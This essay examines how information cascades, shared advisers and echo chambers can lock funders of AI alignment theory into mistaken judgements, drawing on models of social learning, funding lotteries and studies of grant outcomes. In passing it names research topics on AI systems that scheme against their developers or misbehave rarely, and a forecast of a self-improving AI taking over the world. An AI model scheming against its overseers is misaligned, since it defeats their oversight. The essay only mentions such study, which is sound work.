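She would also have endorsed it if her impression had been favourable, so the fourth adviser learns nothing from her verdict. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was in. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, calls this outcome a "complete blockage of learning".

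If the first two advisers disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third starts afresh. The chance that this keeps happening shrinks quickly, from 21% after two advisers to 4.4% after four and 0.04% after ten. The chance that the line eventually settles on the wrong answer is

0.195 × (1 + 0.21 + 0.21² + …) = 0.195 / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.247

or about 25%, however many advisers follow. A single adviser would be wrong 30% of the time, so a hundred advisers who speak in turn are hardly better than one.

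Advisers do much better if they write down their verdicts before hearing anyone else's. A majority of five is wrong when no more than two of them are right:

0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ ≈ 0.002 + 0.028 + 0.132 ≈ 0.163

The equivalent sum for nine advisers, with up to four of them right, is

0.3⁹ + 9 × 0.7 × 0.3⁸ + 36 × 0.7² × 0.3⁷ + 84 × 0.7³ × 0.3⁶ + 126 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.099

A group of three independent advisers is wrong about 22% of the time, a group of five about 16%, and a group of nine about 10%. Even the group of three does better than an endless line of advisers who listen to each other.

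A funder that treats each endorsement as independent will be far too confident. If ten advisers endorse an agenda in turn, the funder will put the odds of relevance at about 4,800 to 1 (2.33¹⁰). The odds should be about 3 to 1, because only the first two verdicts contained any information.

The example assumes a 50% chance that an agenda is relevant, which is higher than most people would give an alignment theory. But the calculation is the same if 10% of agendas are relevant and advisers endorse any agenda with more than a 10% chance of relevance, as they should when success is worth ten times the cost. An unbroken line of endorsements then raises the chance from 10% to about 25%. About a quarter of the relevant agendas end up with an unbroken line of rejections, which should worry a hits-based funder more than the irrelevant agendas it funds.

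### The order of advisers and the effect of news

Consulting the best adviser first can make the group's answer worse. Suppose advisers give their verdicts in turn, the first is right 71% of the time, the others are right 70% of the time, and everyone knows this. The second adviser should follow the first even if his own impression differs, and so should everyone after him, so the group is wrong 29% of the time. If the first adviser is right only 69% of the time, the second should trust his own impression. His verdict then adds information, and the group is wrong only about 20% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better to hear from the least accurate people first, though they doubt that this order would arise by itself.

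They also stress that cascades are fragile. A cascade depends on the evidence of only a few early people, so public news weaker than one adviser's impression can be enough to make later advisers rely on their own impressions again. When those impressions are right 75% of the time, a line of 1,000 people ends up with the right answer 81% of the time without public news, 86% with an average of one piece of news along the way, and 98% with an average of ten. In a New Mexico village in the 1940s, 60% of growers adopted a new kind of corn that yielded three times as much as the old one. Two years later only 3% still grew it, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

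The villagers could check their opinion of the corn by tasting it. In alignment theory, a new proof or counterexample can similarly correct opinion about an agenda's progress, but much less information arrives about its relevance. A mistaken consensus about relevance could therefore last for years on very little evidence.

The model also assumes that advisers give only yes-or-no verdicts and don't share their reasons. If they shared their impressions, a long enough run of contrary ones would reverse the mistake. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that groups generally reach the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. In the example, the third adviser could say "57%" instead of "yes", and the fourth could work out that the third's own impression had been unfavourable. A funder can easily get some of this benefit by asking each adviser for a probability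 and the reasons for it.

### When it helps to share less

People can also share all their evidence and still abandon the truth if their opinions determine what they test next. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Kevin Zollman imagines four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on whichever treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both get a discouraging result, which a better treatment would produce 40% of the time and a worse one 60%.

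If everyone hears both results, the odds fall by a factor of (0.4/0.6)², or 0.44. Even the most optimistic researcher now gives the new treatment only a 46% chance, so all four abandon it and no further evidence about it appears. This happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the optimist had heard only her own result, she would have stayed at about 56% and run another test, which might have corrected the mistake.

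Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results, while in others everyone saw all the results. The rings were more likely to settle on the better treatment but took much longer. Zollman also tried every possible network of up to six researchers, and four of the five most reliable had just enough links to connect everyone. A run of bad luck discourages everyone at once in a fully connected group, but somebody in a sparse group usually carries on testing.

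Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2016) that the ring's advantage is much narrower than it first seemed. Zollman had made the two treatments almost identical, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With six researchers, the ring's advantage shrank to about two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 53%. It was also small in large groups. With 100 researchers, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

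Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that sharing less helps only when a problem is hard, meaning it has few researchers, little data and rival theories that are difficult to tell apart. Even then, they thought collecting more data or having some people keep testing the less popular option would be better than sharing less. They also cite a model in which some members try to sway the group towards a favoured view, and better-connected groups do better. That model may apply to a funder whose advisers have a stake in an agenda.

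It is still true more generally that a group benefits if its members disagree for a while. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that many apparently different ways of improving a group's answers work by prolonging disagreement. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, describe restricting communication as only one of five ways to avoid settling too early. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that too much disagreement can delay agreement on a theory that works. Experiments with people suggest a compromise. In one that Stafford describes in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, groups did best when members saw each other's solutions only every third round.

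What people share also matters. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated a dispute between the oxygen theory of combustion and the older phlogiston theory. Under the phlogiston theory, burning releases a substance, so solids should lose mass. Half the agents observed how much gas a burning solid took up, and the other half observed its mass, which rose. When the agents shared only what they expected to observe under each theory, the first half came to favour phlogiston and the second half oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both halves chose oxygen.

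Deference helped the first half because the second half had decisive evidence. The result also suggests that advisers could discuss the details of an agenda for years without influencing one another's views on whether it is the right one.

Alignment theory looks like one of the hard problems for which Zollman's result holds, since it has few researchers and little data. But in his model, a better option survives until researchers learn from tests that it is better. If no one can yet test an agenda's relevance, limiting communication will keep bad agendas alive as well as good ones. This has some value if tests become possible later, but it doesn't help a funder choose between agendas now.

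### Cognitive islands

The models so far leave out how people choose whom to listen to. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, argues that in some subjects people can get stuck with a bad choice. He calls a subject subtle if outsiders have no test for good work in it, and isolated if it has no links to another subject that has such a test. Particle physics is subtle but not isolated. Few people can judge a particle physicist's work, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor runs. A subject that is both subtle and isolated is a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise other experts. Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and art.

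He also describes near-islands, or "cognitive swamps", where tests exist but are obscure or hard to apply, as in high finance before the mortgage crash. Logicians and proof-checking software can examine the mathematics in agent foundations, so it is not an island. Its relevance to alignment is closer to a swamp. Future AI systems may provide a test, but until then a funder needs good judgement about relevance to recognise an adviser who has it.

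Nguyen argues that expert advice can still be useful on an island, because people who seek it usually know something already and can build on it. In one of his examples, an academic adviser keeps raising arguments that change Nguyen's mind. Nguyen judges each argument himself, but he can also infer that the adviser is better at finding them. A funder with fairly good judgement can improve in the same way.

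A funder whose judgement is badly wrong will tend to get worse, even if nobody involved is lazy or dishonest. Nguyen says that people risk a runaway echo chamber when they use their own views to choose the people they rely on to check those views, and have no independent way to discover a failure.

A small lean can grow quickly under these conditions. Suppose a funder thinks an agenda is 60% likely to be relevant and meets four possible advisers, two who endorse the agenda and two who reject it. The funder believes each adviser has a 50% chance of being discerning. Discerning advisers are right 90% of the time, and the others are right half the time. Because the funder already leans towards the agenda, it should think that an adviser who endorses the agenda has a 54% chance of being discerning and one who rejects it has a 46% chance.

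This slight preference is rational. But suppose the funder then appoints the two supporters and forgets the two critics. On these assumptions, an adviser is right 70% of the time on average, so each endorsement multiplies the odds by 2.33, and the funder's estimate rises from 60% to 89%. The funder will now give the critics only a 27% chance of being discerning, although it has learned nothing new about them. A second funder that started at 40% and did the same would appoint the critics and end at 11%.

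If either funder had counted all four opinions, they would have cancelled out and left its estimate unchanged. The mistake was to choose advisers who agreed and then count their agreement as evidence. Nguyen considers the more radical remedy of listening to everyone, but he cites simulations by Bert Baumgaertner in which this works only if confident people are more often right. Otherwise, it spreads the beliefs people hold most stubbornly.

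### Avin's simulation of funding by lottery

A lottery needs no advisers, so it avoids the problem of choosing them. Shahar Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* tests how well this could work by simulating a field of science on a grid. Each square is a possible project, neighbouring squares are similar projects, and the height of a square is the value of the project's results. The simulation places hills on the grid at random, with one scientist for every 200 squares. Scientists work on grants lasting two to seven years. When a grant ends, they add the value of their project to the field's total and apply to work on the highest square next to them. They compete against newcomers at random locations, and roughly a fifth of applicants succeed.

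Avin compared several rules for choosing among the applicants:

- An all-knowing funder picks the projects with the highest true value. No real funder could do this, so it serves as an ideal for comparison.
- Peer review picks the best projects it can see, which are those within two squares of a present or past project. It rejects all others.
- A lottery picks at random.
- The "old boys" rule renews everybody's funding and admits no newcomers.
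- "Triage" gives half the grants to the best visible projects and draws lots for the other half among projects that reviewers can't see.

Reviewers in this simulation judge familiar projects with perfect accuracy but don't consider unfamiliar ones. At the start, they can see at most about a tenth of the grid. Avin based this limited view partly on an experiment in which proposals scored best when about half of their key terms were new to the literature, and much worse when more than 70% were.

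The value of a project also changes over time. Once someone completes a project, nobody gains anything by repeating it. In most of the experiments, a major discovery also reduced the value of similar projects and created a new hill elsewhere.

After 50 simulated years, the lottery had produced much more value than peer review on grids of 100 by 100 squares or larger. With all the changes in value switched on, the lottery and triage did about as well on large grids as the all-knowing funder. Peer review kept sending scientists back to areas they had already worked out, while the lottery sent some to new ones. The lottery's advantage depended on the reviewers' short sight. It held when they could see two or three squares, while triage stayed ahead of peer review even when they could see four or five.

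The simulation's assumptions limit what it can show about trust in people. All of Avin's simulated scientists are equally skilled, so the results can't show whether reputation is a useful guide to ability. When he says that random choice beats choosing by past performance, he means the past performance of similar projects, and he says his results would not extend to funders that back people instead of projects. Every project in the simulation succeeds, and an unpromising one is just worth little, so a lottery never funds incoherent work. In *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, Avin (2018) accepts that models of this kind are fairly abstract, and in the earlier paper he warns against basing policy directly on a single one.

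The simulation reflects an old disagreement. Michael Polanyi defended peer review because it keeps out cranks, even though it occasionally rejects an original project. Donald Gillies replied that rejecting such a project does far more harm than funding some bad ones, which is essentially the argument for hits-based giving. But Gillies concluded that funders should choose at random, while hits-based funders usually conclude that they should trust an exceptional person's judgement.

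Some funders already use lotteries. *Mavericks and Lotteries* describes three schemes for unusual ideas that include a random draw, two in New Zealand and one at the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany. Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* recommends a more limited version, which uses a draw to choose between good proposals that reviewers can't rank against each other.

A limited lottery would suit alignment theory better than an unrestricted one. In the earlier worked example, a strong record raised the chance of success from 10% to 25%. Drawing only from the 240 applicants with strong records, instead of all 1,000, would keep that information. If the funder's advisers can't tell which of those 240 have relevant agendas, the funder loses nothing by drawing lots and will probably support a wider range of agendas. Suppose each agenda independently has a 10% chance of being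 relevant. Ten grants for one agenda have a 10% chance of supporting anything relevant, while ten grants for different agendas have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The expected number of relevant grants is one in both cases, but the tenth grant for the same agenda will probably achieve less than the first grant for a new one.

A lottery also can't start a cascade among people who understand it. If a funder announces that it chose a grant by lottery, other funders have no reason to treat the choice as an endorsement.

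### Chains of trust

A funder may trust a reviewer's praise for a theorist because an adviser vouches for the reviewer. Open Philanthropy's 2017 renewal for MIRI partly followed this pattern, since an adviser thought highly of the reviewer who praised logical induction.

Endorsements become weaker evidence further along such a chain. Suppose a reviewer who can judge relevance endorses 60% of the agendas that would work and 20% of the rest, like the adviser in the earlier illustration, and one who can't judge it endorses 40% of each. The value of an endorsement then depends on how likely the reviewer is to be able to judge relevance.

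| Chance that the reviewer can judge relevance | Effect of an endorsement on the odds | Chance that the agenda would work, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Multiplied by 3 | 25% |
| 75% | Multiplied by 2.2 | 20% |
| 50% | Multiplied by 1.7 | 16% |
| 0% | No change | 10% |

The adviser's recommendation helps only if it moves the funder up this table. Nguyen's problem recurs at every link, because the adviser would need some ability to judge relevance in order to vouch for the reviewer's, and the funder would need some in order to choose the adviser.

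The chain can also form a loop. A grant makes the theorist better known and pays for students and collaborators. A few years later the funder may ask around and find that more people admire the work. If some of them were impressed by the grant, the funder will be counting its own earlier decision as new evidence. The adviser may also gain a reputation for spotting talent because the people he recommended became prominent, even though his recommendations helped make them prominent. Opinions shaped by the grant in these ways add little under Goldman's rule for weighing agreement.

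### Many funders with the same advisers

Supporters of hits-based giving can also cite these models. Karnofsky argued that a funder who waits for experts to agree will miss unusual ideas, and in the cascade model about a quarter of relevant agendas are unanimously rejected. A funder willing to act on one well-informed person's enthusiasm could rescue some of them. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that an unusually accurate person who speaks late can break a cascade and improve later decisions. If there are many funders, one may support what the others overlook, so no single funder has to be right about everything.

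The arithmetic supports this argument if the funders are independent. Suppose four funders each consult their own line of advisers, and each line wrongly rejects a relevant agenda 24.7% of the time. All four will reject it only 0.4% of the time (0.247⁴). However, 68% of irrelevant agendas will be accepted by at least one funder, compared with 25% if there is only one funder.

If 100 of 1,000 agendas are relevant, moving from one funder to four funds about 24 more of them, along with about 390 more irrelevant ones. If the funders never pay twice for the same agenda, the extra grants are worthwhile when a relevant agenda is worth more than about 17 times its cost, a threshold many hits-based funders would accept.

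The argument fails when the funders share advisers. If all four consult the same line, they accept and reject the same agendas, and together they miss 25% of the relevant ones, just as a single funder would. Even a 50% chance that all four rely on the same line means that they all reject a relevant agenda about 12.5% of the time, roughly 30 times as often as independent funders would.

Shared advisers also make a mistaken choice look well supported, because outsiders see four organisations backing the same theorist. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) uses the philosopher William Wimsatt's term "illusory robustness" for the error of assuming that agreeing sources are independent when they are not. Two funders with separate boards and money are still not independent if both consult the same person before deciding. Funders could check for this overlap by comparing lists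 of the people they consulted about each grant and asking each adviser to name the people whose opinions they had already heard.

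## Signs of lock-in in science and in alignment research

Lock-in occurs when a mistaken judgement persists because later judgements are based on it. Cascades and cognitive islands could in theory cause this, and two studies of scientists have found parts of the process. Dutch researchers who narrowly won an early grant later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly missed one. In biomedicine, outsiders moved into small fields after an eminent scientist died, and many of their papers were highly cited. Funders of alignment theory show some signs of both lock-in and changing their minds, but nobody can yet say which of their judgements were mistaken.

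### Narrow winners and narrow losers

People who win one grant tend to win others, either because past success itself brings more success (the "Matthew effect") or because some people are better. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) separated these explanations with data from the main Dutch scheme for young scientists, which gives €250,000 to people who have recently finished a doctorate. Reviewers score the applicants, and everyone above a line gets a grant. Applicants just above and just below the line had nearly identical scores, so luck largely decided which of them won.

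The researchers compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

| Later career | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Were full professors in 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Over the next eight years, applicants who narrowly won the grant received about €180,000 more from four large Dutch and European competitions than those who narrowly missed it, not counting the original grant. Elsewhere in the ranking, applicants with neighbouring scores did about equally well later, so small differences in quality are unlikely to explain the gap at the funding cutoff.

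Narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant less often than narrow winners, which accounts for roughly 30% to 50% of the 16-percentage-point gap, assuming that those who didn't apply would have done as well as those who did. Among applicants, about 44% of the narrow winners succeeded (26/59), compared with 25% of the narrow losers (10/40). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won, closing about 5 points of the gap. If the winners had instead applied as rarely as the losers, about 18% of them would have won, closing about 8 points.

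The missing applicants had not left academia or moved abroad. Bol and colleagues suggest that these applicants were discouraged or lacked resources. They attribute the rest of the gap, also tentatively, to later reviewers giving credit for the first award or to winners having more time and money to prepare a good proposal. They found no sign that the grant improved the winners' research, since publications, citations and the h-index showed no jump at the funding threshold.

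A funder that later compares the CVs of a winner and a loser from near the funding line would probably take the award as evidence of ability, although it was almost no evidence of that. The lasting advantage came from luck rather than from an error in selection, because the winners were no worse than the people they beat. The €180,000 gap is 40% of the difference in later funding between the best and worst applicants, and some of the other 60% may reflect real differences in merit.

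### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea by identifying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61.

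For each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, an algorithm found other articles with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. This produced 3,076 small subfields, averaging about 76 articles each when the scientist died. The researchers compared them with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive.

After a scientist's death, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while non-collaborators published 8.6% more. The increase among non-collaborators was largest for the most cited papers. They wrote about 38% more papers in the top 1%, but no more in the bottom quarter.

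Most of the growth came from researchers who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics, but their papers drew on newer research and on work from other fields. They didn't usually overturn the subfield's accepted views. This result is compatible with the pivot penalty because Hill and colleagues compared newcomers with researchers who stayed in their own area, while Azoulay and colleagues compared how much newcomers contributed with and without an eminent scientist present.

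Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist. As evidence, non-collaborators' output rose by about 13% after the death of a scientist with above-median citations and by only about 4% after the death of one with fewer. Few of the eminent scientists were in a position to use their power to keep rivals out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH funding panel and another three edited journals.

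The surviving collaborators may have kept some outsiders away. Growth was weaker in subfields where they sat on funding panels, and in those whose papers cited one another more than usual. These are correlations, and several of the differences could be due to chance.

A respected theorist could likewise discourage critics without silencing anyone. If a funder asks who else has examined the theorist's agenda and hears only from admirers, the absence of outside critics is weak evidence that the agenda is sound. But the size of the effect may not carry over. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences organised differently from biomedicine, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Agent foundations looks more like mathematics in this respect. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, which removed a leading group from the subject, but a single event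 with no comparison group can't show whether MIRI's presence had kept others away.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute became MIRI, did as much as anyone to persuade people that advanced AI is dangerous. By 2022 he was publicly saying it was virtually certain to kill everyone. That June, Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should give this estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time. He was especially worried about newcomers, and about opinions that spread as one person defers to another.

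Garfinkel bases his case on Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a small group with little computing power to find a few deep insights and build a program that would rapidly improve itself and take over the world. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and data, and both have since proved central to progress in AI.

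Garfinkel also criticised later arguments that have not yet been proved right or wrong. By the early 2010s, Yudkowsky put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%. Garfinkel thought the arguments of that time had too many gaps to justify such a high figure, partly because they assumed a very sudden jump in AI's abilities. As far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

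Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because many readers already admired Yudkowsky, who often pointed out his own successes. But a list of failures can't show how often someone is right. A person who made 40 bold forecasts and got 30 of them right would still have ten failures, enough for a list like this one. Even Hanson, who does well in the comparison, had praised an AI project that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel's list does show that Yudkowsky has sometimes been extremely overconfident, but not how his success rate compares with anyone else's.

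Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, made a stronger objection in the discussion that followed. He argued that most people have no comparable list of failures because they have never made a big claim, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". If people choose whom to trust by counting failures, they will favour those who say little or who repeat the average opinion. They may then defer to people who are themselves deferring to others. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought people should correct for that and still take his ideas more seriously than almost anyone else's.

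Garfinkel replied that an unusually original thinker isn't necessarily unusually good at estimating probabilities. This seems right, and it also weakens Ngo's argument that the effective altruism movement's shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was compelling evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. If many members shifted because they deferred to Yudkowsky, as Garfinkel feared, the shift partly reflects his influence. Ngo had better evidence in the list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky that Paul Christiano had just published, because Christiano had examined Yudkowsky's reasons and rejected some.

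Old forecasts also can't refute a new argument. Someone who can follow Yudkowsky's present reasoning should judge it directly, and his mistake about nanotechnology at 20 is a poor reason to reject it. Garfinkel admitted that bringing up such an old prediction might be unfair, but he thought it was still informative because it was also a confident prediction of imminent doom from a new technology. He added that non-experts will always rely partly on arguments and partly on trust.

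The 2008 forecast matters more to a funder of theory than the one about nanotechnology. A mathematical account of ideal reasoning would be more useful if a few programmers were going to build AI from deep insights than if companies were going to train it with huge amounts of data and computing power. An error about how people would build AI is therefore evidence about how well a theorist judges which work will be relevant. But this is only one forecast, and Yudkowsky was right early on that the danger deserved attention.

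When the discussion turned to grants, Rohin Shah, a researcher trained at CHAI, argued that funders can't avoid caring about exact probabilities. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. If that is right, preventing a pandemic that could end humanity matters in only one future in 10,000, compared with one in two if the chance of doom is 50%.

Ngo thought that the choice of whom to trust would rarely change a decision about alignment research. He imagined a group whose value depended on whether Yudkowsky was right about a few claims, with Yudkowsky 90% sure of them and Ngo 10% sure. Suppose a funder halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then gives it 30% of the weight and Ngo's figure the rest:

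0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.21

The group now looks about twice as valuable as it did on Ngo's view alone, and other uncertainties about a grant are often much larger. Shah objected that people who disagree this deeply can differ by a factor of thousands on the value of the same grant, so comparing their confidence in a few claims misses most of the disagreement.

Ngo eventually proposed dividing resources among several views of the problem and spending each share according to that view. Shah thought this was reasonable but noted that the sizes of the shares would still matter a great deal, since cutting one from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the total budget. Dividing a budget this way gives some protection against lock-in, because setting a share too low shrinks an agenda without ending it. The funder would still have to choose the shares, and in an untested field would probably base them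 on reputation.

### Shared advisers and the 2025 call

Alignment funders have had close ties to the people they fund from the beginning. Open Philanthropy took advice on MIRI from Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI, and later funded Christiano's own centre. Evan Hubinger recommended John Wentworth's grant partly on the word of two colleagues at MIRI. Ties like these help errors spread and make them harder to notice, but they don't show that any error has spread.

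Whether a funder changes direction is better evidence about lock-in. In its $40 million call for technical safety research in 2025, Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 research areas as favourites and set a high bar for three.

| Type of research | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking AI systems to expose failures | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Studying sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 |
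| Making models more transparent | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Justifying trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Most of this list is research on current language models, and every project had to study such models or produce insights that could plausibly transfer to them. Agent foundations had only a small place, under one of the headings with a high bar. A funder still committed to the judgement behind its large grants to MIRI is unlikely to have written such a list. The reputation of MIRI's leaders had not locked in the funder's priorities.

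In the call, Open Philanthropy was more receptive to other kinds of theory. The theory topic it most favoured was estimating how often a model will misbehave when the misbehaviour is too rare for random tests to find, which builds on work by Jacob Hilton of ARC and a colleague. Its guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), also invited work on why neural networks generalise well and how likely training is to produce a system that schemes against its developers. According to the copy it posted on the Alignment Forum, Open Philanthropy preferred experiments to theory wherever experiments could answer the question, but accepted that they sometimes can't, for instance when the answer would require searching every possible input. Theorists working on generalisation had to check that real networks don't commonly violate their claims.

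These rules make errors easier to catch, because a failed prediction about a real network can embarrass even a famous theorist. They also disadvantage theories about machines that don't exist yet, whether or not the theories are correct.

A funder can also change direction and end up relying on a different circle of people. Open Philanthropy drew up its list of topics with its technical advisers. It acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and said the topics were not meant to be the objectively most important ones. The favourite topic for theorists came from an organisation that Open Philanthropy already funded and that one of its former advisers had led at first. That may be because the work is good and easy to check, but an unfamiliar theory of equal quality would have been less likely to be chosen.

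Theorists can also seek money elsewhere. ARIA, a British government agency, lists 15 projects it is funding in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, including one to formalise eliciting latent knowledge, ARC's original agenda. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has published research questions for many disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Extra funders protect an agenda only if they have separate advisers, and neither list shows whom the agency consulted.

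### How scepticism could starve a sound theory

Most worries about deference concern funders who trust a theorist too much. A funder could also trust sceptical advisers too much, and that mistake might take longer to discover, because unfunded research produces no results that could prove the sceptics wrong.

When Open Philanthropy steered applicants away from studying the nature of agency in 2025, its warning was honest and probably saved some of them time. But the Dutch study suggests that discouraged researchers often stop applying. Suppose 20 strong theorists would respond to a neutral call, and each discouraging call reduces that number by a third, which is roughly the difference between the study's narrow winners and narrow losers. After three discouraging calls, only about six would apply. The funder might not realize that its own warnings had driven the others away, and conclude that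 the subject had run out of good people.

Slow progress can mislead a funder in the same way. Suppose a sound theory needs 60 years of one researcher's work to produce its first useful result. Fifteen researchers could produce it in four years, while three would need 20. A funder reviewing the group of three after five years would see no useful result, just as if the theory were worthless. If the funder then cut the group to one, the theory would look even less promising at the next review.

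The sceptics still have a good case, since the rise of deep learning has made the doubts of Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016 more credible. Money spent on a neglected theory also can't fund research that might help with systems people already use. And Open Philanthropy did let newcomers apply, since anyone could begin with a 300-word proposal, and people with an entirely new approach could ask for a planning grant of three to six months.

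### Error or patience

Suppose a funder supports the same theory for ten years on the advice of the same few people, and nothing useful comes of it. The funder may be locked into a mistake, or it may be patient with work that takes 20 years. Its records would contain the same renewals and praise in either case. A funder that refuses to support the theory for ten years could also be right or wrong without learning which. Only a test of the theory could show whether either funder was right, and a change of direction doesn't test the theory. For example, Open Philanthropy may have moved towards language models because researchers could now run experiments on them, which doesn't show that the older theories were wrong.

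Alignment theory lacks the data that both studies of scientists used. Bol and colleagues followed two groups of nearly equal applicants, and Azoulay and colleagues counted citations to the newcomers' work. Alignment funders could copy the Dutch comparison if they scored every applicant, kept the scores and followed the applicants just above and just below the funding line. They would need about 90 people on each side to detect a difference as large as 26% versus 10%, which several funders could reach together in a few years. They would then know whether one grant to a theorist makes the next more likely, regardless of merit, but not whether the theorist was right.
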